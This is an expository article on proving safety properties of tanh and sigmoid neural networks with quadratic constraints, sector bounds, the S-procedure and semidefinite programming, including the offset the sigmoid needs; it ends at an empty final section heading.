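# Quadratic constraints for sigmoid, tanh and other saturating activations

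## Saturating activations and proofs by quadratic constraints

Quadratic constraints are inequalities of degree at most two that a component's input and output always satisfy. Control engineers have long used them to reason about components that are too difficult to model exactly, and researchers have recently applied them to neural networks. In a network, the component is the activation function, a fixed curve that each neuron applies to its signal. Tanh and the sigmoid are called saturating activation functions because their S-shaped curves level off at both ends. Quadratic constraints on these curves help prove that a network behaves acceptably on every input in some set, which testing cannot do because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs.

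### Neurons and flat curves

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a weight matrix W, a bias vector b and an activation function φ. One row of W and the matching entry of b belong to one neuron. The neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds its bias to get a single number x, and outputs y = φ(x). With u for the network's input and f(u) for its output, a network with two layers of neurons computes

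x₁ = W₀u + b₀, y₁ = φ(x₁)
x₂ = W₁y₁ + b₁, y₂ = φ(x₂)
f(u) = W₂y₂ + b₂

where φ acts on each entry separately. Deeper networks repeat the middle line.

The two standard saturating activations have these properties:

| | tanh | sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) |
| Limit as x → −∞ | −1 | 0 |
| Limit as x → +∞ | 1 | 1 |
| Value at x = 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Derivative, in terms of the output y | 1 − y² | y(1 − y) |
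| Steepest slope, at x = 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Sigmoid and tanh are the same curve up to shifting and stretching, because the sigmoid of x equals (1 + tanh(x/2))/2. Both curves flatten near their limits because a factor in the derivative goes to zero as the output y approaches either limit. At x = 3, tanh is already about 0.995 and its slope is about 0.01, and increasing the input from 3 to 300 raises the output by less than 0.005. A neuron whose input stays in such a region is saturated. Its output is almost constant, so disturbances in earlier layers barely change it, which ought to make the network easier to prove safe.

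### What a certificate has to establish

A safety certificate is a proof that a network maps every input in a given set U to an allowed output. For an image classifier, U might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and the allowed outputs are those in which the correct class has the highest score. For a network that controls a machine, U might be a range of sensor readings, and the allowed outputs might be the commands within the machine's limits. Many such requirements can be written as inequalities c·f(u) ≤ d, where f(u) is the network's output for input u, c is a fixed vector and d is a fixed number.

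Without activation functions, the network would be a single linear map plus a constant, and one could easily maximize c·f(u) over a box of inputs by setting each input to its upper or lower end according to the sign of its coefficient. This method generally fails once the network has activation functions. The ReLU, max(0, x), preserves some of the simplicity because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any property of a ReLU network that can be written in linear arithmetic over the real numbers, but exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network.

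For tanh and the sigmoid, nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) showed that deciding the verification problem for a class of activations that includes both is equivalent to an open problem of the logician Alfred Tarski, which asks whether an algorithm can settle every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Tarski conjectured that one can, and this was still unproven in September 2026, according to *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026). A practical method can avoid the question by accepting a weaker guarantee, under which any proof it produces is correct but it sometimes produces none.

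### Deleting the activation and keeping the inequalities

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, introduced DeepSDP, a method built on those terms. They replace the network's activation functions with some inequalities that each neuron's x and y must obey, then try to prove the property for all values that satisfy them.

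The inequalities all have one form. For a single neuron, take a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix Q and the vector (x, y, 1). The activation satisfies the quadratic constraint given by Q if

(x, y, 1) Q (x, y, 1)ᵀ ≥ 0 for every real x, with y = φ(x).

The left side expands to a combination of x², xy, y², x, y and a constant. The last three terms come from the 1 at the end of the vector. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that the usual definition in control theory omits this 1, and that they added it to express facts such as bounded outputs. No combination of x², xy and y² alone can express that tanh stays between −1 and 1. With the 1, this bound can be written as 1 − y² ≥ 0, and the corresponding bound for the sigmoid as y(1 − y) ≥ 0.

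Tanh also satisfies y(x − y) ≥ 0, because its curve lies between the horizontal axis and the line y = x. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat this inequality and 1 − y² ≥ 0 as the generic constraints for tanh, to use when nothing better is available. Quadratic constraints can also describe the input set. For example, an input u between −1 and 1 satisfies 1 − u² ≥ 0.

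The reasoning is sound because each inequality holds at every point of the activation's curve. The numbers inside the real network therefore satisfy all the inequalities for any input, so a property of every combination the inequalities allow is also a property of the real computations. However, the inequalities also allow combinations that no input produces, such as x = 1 with y = 0.9, although tanh(1) is about 0.76. If one of these combinations violates the safety property, the method gives no proof, even though the network may be safe. A failed attempt is thus weak evidence of danger, because it doesn't yield an input on which the network violates the property, and there may be none.

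### The S-procedure

It remains to prove that one quadratic inequality follows from several others. Control theory has a standard tool for this, the S-procedure, and the clearest short statement of it for neural networks comes from Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, a tutorial of 2021. Suppose g₁ ≥ 0, …, gₘ ≥ 0 are the known inequalities and g₀ ≥ 0 is the one to prove. Look for non-negative numbers τ₁, …, τₘ, the multipliers, such that

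g₀ − τ₁g₁ − … − τₘgₘ ≥ 0

for all values of the variables whatsoever. If such numbers exist, the proof is over. Wherever the known quantities are non-negative, g₀ is at least a sum of non-negative terms.

The new condition is useful because it drops all the side conditions. A quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue, and a computer can check that directly.

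With one known inequality that some point satisfies strictly, the S-procedure can prove every true implication, because a suitable multiplier always exists. With several, it can fail to prove a true implication. For example, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 imply xy ≥ 0, but the S-procedure cannot prove this because no choice of τ₁ and τ₂ makes xy − τ₁x − τ₂y nonnegative everywhere. Along the line y = −x, the expression equals −x² + (τ₂ − τ₁)x, which is negative for large x.

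### One neuron in full

Take a network with a single neuron, y = tanh(x), and inputs with |x| ≤ 1. The goal is to prove |y| ≤ 1, using only the input bound 1 − x² ≥ 0 and the constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0. The proof is one identity:

1 − y² = (1 − x²) + 2·y(x − y) + (x − y)².

The identity holds because the right side expands to 1 − x² + 2xy − 2y² + x² − 2xy + y², which simplifies to 1 − y². Each of the three terms on the right is non-negative, the first by the assumption on the input, the second by the constraint on tanh and the third because it is a square, so 1 − y² ≥ 0. In the S-procedure, the multipliers are 1 and 2 and the remainder is (x − y)². The matrix of the remainder with respect to (x, y, 1) has rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and its eigenvalues are 2, 0 and 0.

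The proof did not use the fact that tanh never exceeds 1, and the same identity gives a tighter bound when the input range is smaller. Replacing the two 1s with r² shows that |x| ≤ r implies |y| ≤ r. For r = 1/2 the bound is 0.5, while the true maximum is about 0.46. For r = 10 the bound is 10, which is useless because tanh stays below 1.

One can find the multipliers 1 and 2 without guessing. Suppose the aim is the smallest d for which these constraints prove y² ≤ d. With multiplier τ on 1 − x² and λ on y(x − y), the remainder is

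d − y² − τ(1 − x²) − λy(x − y) = (d − τ) + τx² − λxy + (λ − 1)y².

This is non-negative for all x and y exactly when d ≥ τ, λ > 1 and 4τ(λ − 1) ≥ λ². So τ must be at least λ²/(4(λ − 1)), which has a minimum of 1 at λ = 2. The smallest possible d is therefore 1, which requires τ = 1 and λ = 2, the values in the identity.

No proof from the same two facts could do better, because the point x = 1, y = 1 satisfies both. Adding 1 − y² ≥ 0 would not help, since the point satisfies that too. If the safety requirement were |y| ≤ 0.8, the network would meet it, because tanh(1) is about 0.76, but these constraints could not prove it. This failure is due entirely to how loosely the inequalities fit the curve, not to the S-procedure.

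### From one neuron to a network

For a real network, a semidefinite program does the search. This is an optimisation problem in which the unknowns enter a matrix linearly and the matrix must be positive semidefinite (or, with the sign reversed, negative semidefinite). Such problems are convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

To set one up, Fazlyab and colleagues collect the network's input, all the neuron outputs and a final 1 into one long vector ξ. Every neuron's x is a weighted sum of entries of ξ, with the bias as the weight on the final 1. Its triple (x, y, 1) is therefore Eξ for some matrix E that one can read off from the weights, and its quadratic constraint becomes ξᵀ(EᵀQE)ξ ≥ 0. All the constraints now speak about the same vector, so one can add them up, each with its own multiplier. The condition to satisfy is

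M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

where the sign ⪯ 0 means that the matrix is negative semidefinite. M_in holds the weighted constraints on the input set and M_mid those on the neurons. M_out encodes the property to prove: for the requirement c·f(u) ≤ d, the product ξᵀM_out ξ equals 2(c·f(u) − d). Multiplying the inequality by ξᵀ on the left and ξ on the right gives three numbers whose sum is at most zero. For any real run of the network the first two are non-negative, so the third is at most zero, and that is the safety property. The weights are fixed numbers and the multipliers are the unknowns. The solver can also treat d as an unknown and minimise it, which gives the tightest upper bound on c·f(u) that the method can certify.

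This combines many constraints, so the weakness of the S-procedure applies here too. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) analysed it for ReLU networks in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*. The exact problem is to optimise a quadratic function under quadratic constraints, and the DeepSDP program is the dual of a relaxed version of that problem. The relaxed and exact answers generally differ, but they found conditions under which the two are equal for networks with one neuron and for some with a single layer.

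Fazlyab and colleagues measured how far their bound, DeepSDP, exceeds the true maximum output of randomly generated ReLU networks with ten inputs and one output, averaging over 100 networks for each depth. With two hidden layers, the true maximum was 2.04, DeepSDP gave 2.52, and a faster method based on linear programming gave 7.62. At five layers, DeepSDP gave 218.8 and the linear programme 3004.9, but no exact value was available. DeepSDP's running time rose from under a second for one layer to 165 seconds for five. For tanh, Khalife and colleagues solved the same kind of semidefinite programme with the generic pair of constraints, and so with two multipliers per neuron, in 17.6 seconds on average for networks with 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons.

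Fazlyab and colleagues used only the ReLU in their experiments, which favors the method. Three conditions, y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0, describe the ReLU exactly, so for a single neuron they allow no input-output pairs that the ReLU cannot produce. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) also distinguishes activations that have an exact polynomial description from smooth ones such as tanh, whose curve earlier work had to approximate. Tanh involves the exponential function, and no finite list of polynomial inequalities describes its curve exactly. Any certificate for a tanh or sigmoid network therefore depends on which inexact inequalities its author supplies, because the solver can only choose their weights.

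## The sector bound for tanh

The one-neuron proof relied mainly on the inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0, which is a sector bound. Control engineers have used sector bounds since the 1940s to describe components whose exact behaviour they do not know.

### The definition

Take two slopes a ≤ b. An activation function φ satisfies the sector bound [a, b] about the origin if

(y − ax)(bx − y) ≥ 0 for every real x, with y = φ(x).

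*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) uses this product form and interprets it geometrically to mean that the curve lies between the two lines of slope a and b through the origin. For any nonzero x, dividing by x² gives (y/x − a)(b − y/x) ≥ 0, which holds exactly when a ≤ y/x ≤ b. The product form is correct for both signs of x, but it can't be shortened to ax ≤ y ≤ bx, because the order of the two lines flips when x is negative.

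At x = 0 the condition becomes −y² ≥ 0, so the function must pass through the origin. Fazlyab and colleagues list φ(0) = 0 as a separate assumption, but the product form already implies it. *Absolute stability*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Siena, uses ax² ≤ xy ≤ bx², which places no limit on y at x = 0 because every term is zero. The notes also assume that the function is continuous, which, together with the finite bounds on y/x for x ≠ 0, implies that it passes through the origin.

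The sigmoid equals 1/2 at zero, so it satisfies no sector bound about the origin. A sector bound can hold about another point (x₀, y₀), with x − x₀ in place of x and y − y₀ in place of y. Setting x = x₀ shows that this point must lie on the curve.

A function must pass through the origin to satisfy a sector bound, but this is not sufficient, even if its output is bounded. The sign function is −1 for negative x, 0 at zero and 1 for positive x. For positive x, the ratio y/x is 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, so no finite b works.

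### Why tanh lies in [0, 1]

With a = 0 and b = 1, the condition on y = tanh(x) is y(x − y) ≥ 0. For positive x, y is positive because eˣ is larger than e⁻ˣ. The difference x − y is 0 at x = 0, and its derivative is 1 − (1 − y²) = y² ≥ 0, so it is non-negative for positive x. Both factors of y(x − y) are therefore non-negative. For negative x, both factors change sign because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so their product is unchanged and the bound holds for every real x.

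The argument used only φ(0) = 0 and a derivative between 0 and 1. In general, a function that passes through the origin and whose derivative is always between a and b satisfies the sector bound [a, b], because by the mean value theorem y/x equals the derivative at some point between 0 and x. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to replace one assumption with the other.

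Neither 0 nor 1 can be improved as long as the bound has to hold on the whole line. For the upper number, use the inequality tanh(t) ≤ t just proved. The derivative of tanh at t is 1 − tanh²(t), which is at least 1 − t². Adding up these slopes from 0 to x gives

tanh(x) ≥ x − x³/3 for x ≥ 0,

so tanh(x)/x is at least 1 − x²/3 and tends to 1 as x shrinks to zero. Any b below 1 therefore fails close to the origin. The sector [0, 0.99], for instance, fails at x = 0.17, where the ratio is about 0.9905. For the lower number, tanh(x) is less than 1, so tanh(x)/x is less than 1/x, which falls below any positive a once x reaches 1/a. The sector [0.01, 1] fails at x = 100 and at every larger x. If the inputs are known to stay in a bounded interval, this second failure may never occur, and a local bound can then use a positive a.

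### The matrix form

A semidefinite program needs the inequality as a symmetric matrix acting on (x, y, 1). Since y(x − y) = xy − y², twice this expression equals (x, y, 1) Q (x, y, 1)ᵀ with

| | x | y | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **y** | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the inequality avoids fractions and halves the multiplier that a proof needs. For a general sector [a, b], the top-left block has rows (−2ab, a + b) and (a + b, −2). The last row and column are zero because a sector constraint about the origin has no linear or constant terms, so it does not need the 1 in (x, y, 1).

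The determinant of the top-left block is −(b − a)², which is negative whenever a < b, so the block has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. For the sector [0, 1], they are about 0.41 and −2.41. A useful constraint needs both signs, because every pair (x, y) would satisfy the inequality if neither eigenvalue were negative, and only the origin would satisfy it if both were.

For a network with n neurons, let x and y now be the columns of all n inputs and all n outputs. Give neuron i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and put the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. Then

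2 Σ λᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) = (xᵀ, yᵀ) [0, Λ; Λ, −2Λ] (x; y) ≥ 0,

where the semicolons separate the rows of blocks. Yin and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for general sectors by expanding the matrix product into this sum, in which each term is non-negative. A network with six layers of 64 neurons has 384 such multipliers.

Giving each neuron its own multiplier rules out outputs that a shared multiplier allows. Fazlyab and colleagues also state a sector bound for whole vectors, which reduces to the single inequality Σ yᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0 when every neuron has the sector [0, 1]. For two neurons with inputs 2 and 0, this inequality allows the outputs 1 and 1, because 1·(2 − 1) + 1·(0 − 1) = 0. But a tanh neuron with input 0 must output 0. With separate multipliers, the second neuron must satisfy −y₂² ≥ 0, so its output must be 0.

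The constraint has another form that helps when one is designing a network and not only checking it. Junnarkar and colleagues shift and stretch the output so that the sector [a, b] becomes [−1, 1]. For tanh the new output is z = 2y − x, and

x² − z² = 4y(x − y),

so the sector bound is the same statement as |z| ≤ |x|. In other words, tanh(x) equals x/2 plus an error of at most |x|/2. The matrix of the new inequality has Λ and −Λ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which simplifies the search for controllers that keep a machine stable.

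### The region that the sector allows

The constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 holds when y lies between 0 and x, so the allowed pairs (x, y) form two wedges that touch at the origin. At x = 5 it allows any output from 0 to 5, while the true value is about 0.9999. Tanh lies strictly inside the wedges except at the origin, whereas the ReLU runs along their edges, where y(x − y) is exactly zero. This is one reason the ReLU is easier to describe. *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees* (Drummond, Turner and Duncan, 2021) lists six properties that can be turned into constraints on an activation function. Tanh has three of them (a sector bound, a slope bound and a bounded output), and the ReLU has five.

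Every line y = dx with d from 0 to 1 satisfies the same bound as tanh, since y(x − y) = d(1 − d)x² ≥ 0. All of these lines except d = 0 are unbounded. Together they fill the two wedges, because any allowed pair with x ≠ 0 lies on the line with d = y/x. A certificate that uses only the sector bound therefore also covers every network that replaces each tanh with multiplication by a number from 0 to 1, chosen separately for each neuron and each input. The one-neuron proof could not give a better bound than |y| ≤ r for inputs with |x| ≤ r because the identity function (d = 1) also satisfies the sector bound.

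The sector also contains functions that go up and down. An example is

y = x(1 + sin 10x)/2,

for which y/x always lies between 0 and 1. Its slope is about 3.6 at x = π/5 and about −4.2 at x = 3π/10, and the swings grow without limit further out. As Fazlyab and colleagues point out, a sector bound places no restriction on slope. For that one needs a constraint on pairs of points. The function need not even be continuous: if y = x at rational x and y = 0 elsewhere, y(x − y) is zero everywhere.

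Drummond and colleagues attribute the conservatism of such methods to exactly this, since their worst-case bounds hold for all functions that satisfy the constraints.

### Other saturating functions through the origin

The proof for tanh also works for a class of functions that *Signal Preserving Weight Initialization for Odd-Sigmoid Activations* (Lee, Choi and Kim, 2025) defines for choosing the starting weights for training. A function f belongs to the class if it is bounded, strictly increasing and continuously differentiable, satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), and has a slope that strictly decreases as x increases from 0. For any such function, the ratio f(x)/x is the average slope between 0 and x, so it is positive and at most f′(0). It tends to f′(0) as x approaches 0 and, because f is bounded, to 0 as |x| grows. The tightest sector bound on the whole line is therefore [0, f′(0)].

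| Function | Derivative | Sector bound about the origin | Slope bound | Output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x) | 1 − tanh²(x) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | −1 to 1 |
| arctan(x) | 1/(1 + x²) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | −π/2 to π/2 (about ±1.571) |
| softsign, x/(1 + \|x\|) | 1/(1 + \|x\|)² | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | −1 to 1 |
| error function, erf(x) | (2/√π)e^(−x²) | [0, 2/√π], about [0, 1.128] | [0, 2/√π] | −1 to 1 |

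The slope bound limits the slope of the line joining any two points of the curve. It has the same numbers as the sector bound in every row because all four curves are steepest at the origin and level off far away. The slope bound is still the stronger condition, as the wiggling function above shows.

The output ranges also give the constraints π²/4 − y² ≥ 0 for arctan and 1 − y² ≥ 0 for the other three. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, distinguishes arctan from the logistic sigmoid by its wider range.

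The error function is the integral of a bell curve, scaled so that its limits are ±1. ProofWiki's *Derivative of Error Function* derives the derivative in the table, which is largest at x = 0. A proof that used the sector [0, 1] for this function would be unsound, because at x = 0.1 its value is about 0.1125, which makes y(x − y) negative. The proof can instead use the upper slope 2/√π or rescale the input, because erf(√π·x/2) has slope 1 at the origin and does lie in [0, 1]. Sums need a similar adjustment. Lee and colleagues show that sums of functions in their class stay in the class and that the slopes at the origin add up, so tanh(x) + arctan(x) has the sector bound [0, 2].

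The tanh and softsign rows of the table are identical apart from the derivative. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) notes that softsign approaches its limits much more slowly than tanh. Tanh comes within 0.01 of its limit at x ≈ 2.65, and softsign only at x = 99. The generic constraints are the same for both, so a certificate built on them gives the same bounds for tanh and softsign networks with the same weights. Unlike tanh, softsign satisfies an exact quadratic equation on each side of zero, x − y − xy = 0 for x ≥ 0 and x − y + xy = 0 for x ≤ 0. If the sign of a neuron's input is known, one of these equations describes the neuron completely, but the generic constraints do not include them.

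### Where the sector came from

That the sector bound fails to identify a function was the reason for inventing it. According to Liberzon, in *Absolute Stability of Dynamical Systems (Survey)*, B. V. Bulgakov was the first to study differential equations containing a component about which he assumed only that its curve lies in a given angle. That was in 1942, in work on when controlled systems start to oscillate by themselves. In 1944 A. I. Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov took over this description and asked a new question. They considered a linear system with one nonlinear component φ in a feedback loop, with φ(0) = 0 and

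0 ≤ xφ(x) ≤ kx²,

which is the sector bound [0, k]. They wanted conditions under which the system returns to rest from every starting state, for every φ in the sector. This property became known as absolute stability. Liberzon explains its practical appeal by the way components change during use: engineers cannot predict these changes exactly, so they want a guarantee for the whole class.

In 1949 M. A. Aizerman conjectured that a system is stable for every function in the sector if it is stable for every line φ(x) = hx with h between 0 and k. V. A. Pliss refuted this in 1956 with a third-order system. The ratio φ(x)/x of a curved function changes as the system moves, and a changing ratio can sustain a motion that would die out under any fixed ratio. For the same reason, testing a neural controller with each tanh replaced by various fixed gains does not prove that the feedback loop with tanh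 is stable.

Later work looked for conditions that cover the whole sector at once. Between 1959 and 1961, V.-M. Popov found one stated in terms of the linear part's frequency response. *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems. II* (Zames, 1966) gave conditions for sector nonlinearities that involve circles in the frequency plane. Popov's condition is sufficient but not necessary, since V. A. Yakubovich constructed an absolutely stable system in 1967 that does not meet it.

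Drummond and colleagues trace the quadratic constraints of DeepSDP back to this theory. Engineers still use the sector bound in its original setting, now with neural networks in the feedback loop. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) applies it to neural controllers for the frequency of small local power grids. The stability proof requires a quadratic function of the grid's state to decrease at every time step. It uses the S-procedure to combine this requirement with the many-neuron sector inequality, with one multiplier per neuron.

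## The offset that the sigmoid needs

Tanh, arctan, softsign and the error function all pass through the origin. The sigmoid equals 1/2 at x = 0, so the sector bound for tanh applies to it only after subtracting 1/2 from its output. A proof that omits this shift is wrong, and the solver won't detect the error because it checks only the algebra.

### No sector about the origin contains the sigmoid

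A sector bound [a, b] about the origin requires y/x to stay between a and b for every nonzero x. For the sigmoid, this ratio is about 50 at x = 0.01, about 500 at x = 0.001 and about −50 at x = −0.01. Its magnitude grows without limit as x approaches zero, with opposite signs on the two sides, so no finite a and b work. The equivalent quadratic constraint (y − ax)(bx − y) ≥ 0 also fails at x = 0, where the product equals −1/4 for any a and b.

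With the sector [0, 1], the constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 fails at every input below about 0.659, where the sigmoid crosses the line y = x. Raising the sector's upper slope b to 100 moves the crossing to about 0.005, but the constraint still fails at every negative input, where the sigmoid is positive but the sector contains no positive outputs.

### What the false constraint would prove

Using y(x − y) ≥ 0 for a sigmoid neuron leads to a false conclusion when x is negative. The inequality then holds only if x ≤ y ≤ 0, but the sigmoid is positive everywhere.

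The S-procedure would turn this mistake into something that looks like a certificate. Take a single neuron with inputs between −2 and −1, which satisfy (x + 2)(−1 − x) ≥ 0. The following identity holds for all x and y:

1/24 − y = (1/6)(x + 2)(−1 − x) + (2/3)·y(x − y) + (1/6)(x − 2y + 3/2)².

If all three terms on the right were non-negative, y could be at most 1/24, or about 0.042, but the true outputs lie between 0.119 and 0.269. A solver would accept the proof because the algebra is correct, the multipliers 1/6 and 2/3 are non-negative, and the remainder is a square. The error is the assumption that the term containing y(x − y) is non-negative. Including its multiplier, that term is about −0.23 at x = −1.

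Adding true constraints makes matters worse. The output range 0.119 ≤ y ≤ 0.269 is correct for these inputs, but no pair (x, y) satisfies both it and the false constraint. In fact

y(x − y) + 20(y − 0.119)(0.269 − y) + (1/4)(x + 2)(−1 − x) < −0.08

for all x and y. The left side is a weighted sum of supposedly non-negative terms, yet it is always negative. With large enough multipliers, the S-procedure can then "prove" any quadratic inequality about the neuron, including y ≤ −1000.

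A verifier may therefore use only constraints that the whole curve satisfies. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates this with rectangles that enclose the sigmoid. For inputs between 0 and 1, the rectangle allows every output from 0.5 to about 0.73. The false sector, by contrast, excludes input-output pairs that the real neuron produces.

Fazlyab and colleagues avoid the mistake in their work on DeepSDP by listing the ReLU as both sector-bounded and slope-restricted but the sigmoid only as slope-restricted. The offset doesn't affect a slope bound because subtracting one output from another cancels the 1/2.

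### Moving the centre to (0, 1/2)

The offset disappears if one measures the output from 1/2. Let z = y − 1/2, so that z = 0 at x = 0. The derivative of z is the same as that of y,

y(1 − y) = 1/4 − (y − 1/2)²,

which is positive and at most 1/4. By the mean value theorem, z/x lies between 0 and 1/4 for every nonzero x, so z(x/4 − z) ≥ 0. In terms of y, this is

(y − 1/2)(x/4 + 1/2 − y) ≥ 0 for every real x.

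The sigmoid therefore lies between the horizontal line y = 1/2 and its tangent at the centre, y = 1/2 + x/4. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) gives the sigmoid's second derivative as y(1 − y)(1 − 2y), which is positive for negative inputs and negative for positive ones, so the curve is above the tangent on the left and below it on the right. Neither slope, 0 or 1/4, can be improved on the whole line, because (y − 1/2)/x tends to 1/4 as x approaches zero and to 0 as |x| grows.

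Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, build the offset into their definition of a sector. Writing c for φ(0), they require

(y − (ax + c))((bx + c) − y) ≥ 0 for every real x.

With c = 0 this is the ordinary sector bound about the origin. For the sigmoid, setting c = 1/2, a = 0 and b = 1/4 gives the constraint above.

Multiplying out the constraint gives −y² + xy/4 + y − x/8 − 1/4 ≥ 0. Each product of two different variables appears twice in a symmetric matrix, so each off-diagonal entry is half of the corresponding coefficient:

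| | x | y | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 0 | 1/8 | −1/16 |
| **y** | 1/8 | −1 | 1/2 |
| **1** | −1/16 | 1/2 | −1/4 |

For a layer of n neurons, let λ be the column vector of their multipliers and Λ the diagonal matrix with λ on its diagonal. The weighted sum of the n constraints has a matrix with block rows (0, Λ/8, −λ/16), (Λ/8, −Λ, λ/2) and (−λᵀ/16, λᵀ/2, −s/4), where s is the sum of the multipliers.

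### Why the vector needs a 1

Unlike the matrix for tanh, the matrix for the sigmoid has nonzero entries in its last row and column. These entries produce the terms y, −x/8 and −1/4, all of which come from the offset.

No other choice of quadratic constraint avoids this. Suppose the whole sigmoid curve satisfied

px² + qxy + ry² ≥ 0

for some fixed numbers p, q and r. At x = 0 the left side is r/4, so r cannot be negative. If r is positive, then at any fixed x the inequality holds for every y that is large enough, and it places no upper limit on the output. If r is zero, the term qxy is close to qx/2 for small x and outweighs px². Because it changes sign with x, q must be zero too, and the remaining inequality px² ≥ 0 does not involve y. Any number of constraints of this kind, even combined, would still allow arbitrarily large outputs at every input.

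Including the 1 costs almost nothing, since a network with biases needs it anyway.

### Absorbing the offset in the next layer's bias

Instead of changing the constraint, one can change the way one writes the network. Let y₁ be the outputs of a sigmoid layer and **1** a column of ones. The next layer computes

W₁y₁ + b₁ = W₁(y₁ − **1**/2) + (b₁ + W₁**1**/2).

The right side describes a layer with activation sigmoid(x) − 1/2, followed by a layer with the same weights but different biases. Each new bias is the old one plus half the sum of the weights in its row. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and −1 and bias 0.2 gets the bias 1.2. The network still computes exactly the same function.

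The new activation passes through the origin and satisfies the sector bound [0, 1/4] about it, so its matrix again has zeros in the last row and column. The offset now appears in the proof as part of the bias.

Combettes and Pesquet (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities*, use this shifted activation for a different purpose, which is to study networks with tools from convex optimisation. Their theory covers activation functions that are increasing, have slope at most 1 and take the value 0 at 0. The ordinary sigmoid fails only the last condition, so they subtract 1/2 from it. Softmax turns N scores into N positive numbers that add up to 1. Each output is 1/N when all scores are zero, so they subtract 1/N from every output.

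### Rewriting the sigmoid as a tanh

The formula

sigmoid(x) = 1/2 + tanh(x/2)/2

goes one step further and replaces the activation altogether. A sigmoid network becomes a tanh network if one halves the input of every neuron, halves its output and moves the constant 1/2 into the next bias. For the network with two layers of neurons, the weights and biases change as follows:

| | Sigmoid network | Equivalent tanh network |
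|---|---|---|
| Into the first layer of neurons | W₀, b₀ | W₀/2, b₀/2 |
| Between the two layers | W₁, b₁ | W₁/4, b₁/2 + W₁**1**/4 |
| Output | W₂, b₂ | W₂/2, b₂ + W₂**1**/2 |

The middle weights shrink by a factor of 4 because they lie between two activations, and each activation contributes a factor of 2.

The constraints for the two networks match as well. Write v = x/2 for the input of the tanh neuron and t = 2y − 1 for its output. Then

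t(v − t) = 4(y − 1/2)(x/4 + 1/2 − y) and 1 − t² = 4y(1 − y).

The sector constraint and output-range constraint for tanh are therefore four times those for the sigmoid. Since (v, t, 1) and (x, y, 1) are related by an invertible linear map, the change of variables does not affect whether a matrix is negative semidefinite. The semidefinite programs for the two networks have solutions in exactly the same cases, with multipliers that differ by a factor of 4, and they certify the same bounds.

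The one-neuron proof for tanh with |x| ≤ 1, for example, becomes a proof for the sigmoid with |x| ≤ 2:

y(1 − y) = (4 − x²)/16 + 2(y − 1/2)(x/4 + 1/2 − y) + (x/4 + 1/2 − y)².

All three terms on the right are non-negative, so y lies between 0 and 1. *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks* (2021) uses the same correspondence outside verification, proving its results for tanh and applying them directly to the sigmoid.

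The equivalence applies to networks with fixed weights. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) points out that ordinary backpropagation changes a network differently depending on whether it uses sigmoid or tanh. A sigmoid network and a tanh network trained on the same data will therefore usually not be equivalent.

### The slope of 1/4 does not add robustness

The sigmoid's steepest slope is a quarter of tanh's, so sigmoid networks might seem to respond less to disturbances. The usual measure of this response is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance δ never moves the output by more than Lδ. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a simple upper bound on L, the product of the Lipschitz constants of all the activations and the norms of all the weight matrices. The norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can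 stretch a vector.

For a sigmoid network with one layer of neurons, the Lipschitz bound is ‖W₁‖·(1/4)·‖W₀‖. The equivalent tanh network has an activation constant of 1 and weights half as large, so its bound is the same, (‖W₁‖/2)·1·(‖W₀‖/2). The true Lipschitz constants are equal because the two networks compute the same function. The factor 1/4 only reflects how the sigmoid's input and output are scaled relative to tanh.

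Replacing tanh with the sigmoid without changing the weights lowers the bound by a factor of 4 per layer, but it also changes the function the network computes. If training then increases the weights, the reduction can disappear. The choice of activation matters more when a designer caps the norm of each weight matrix, because a sigmoid network under the same cap can't be as steep. A lower cap could impose the same restriction on a tanh network.

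### Published slopes of 1 and 1/4

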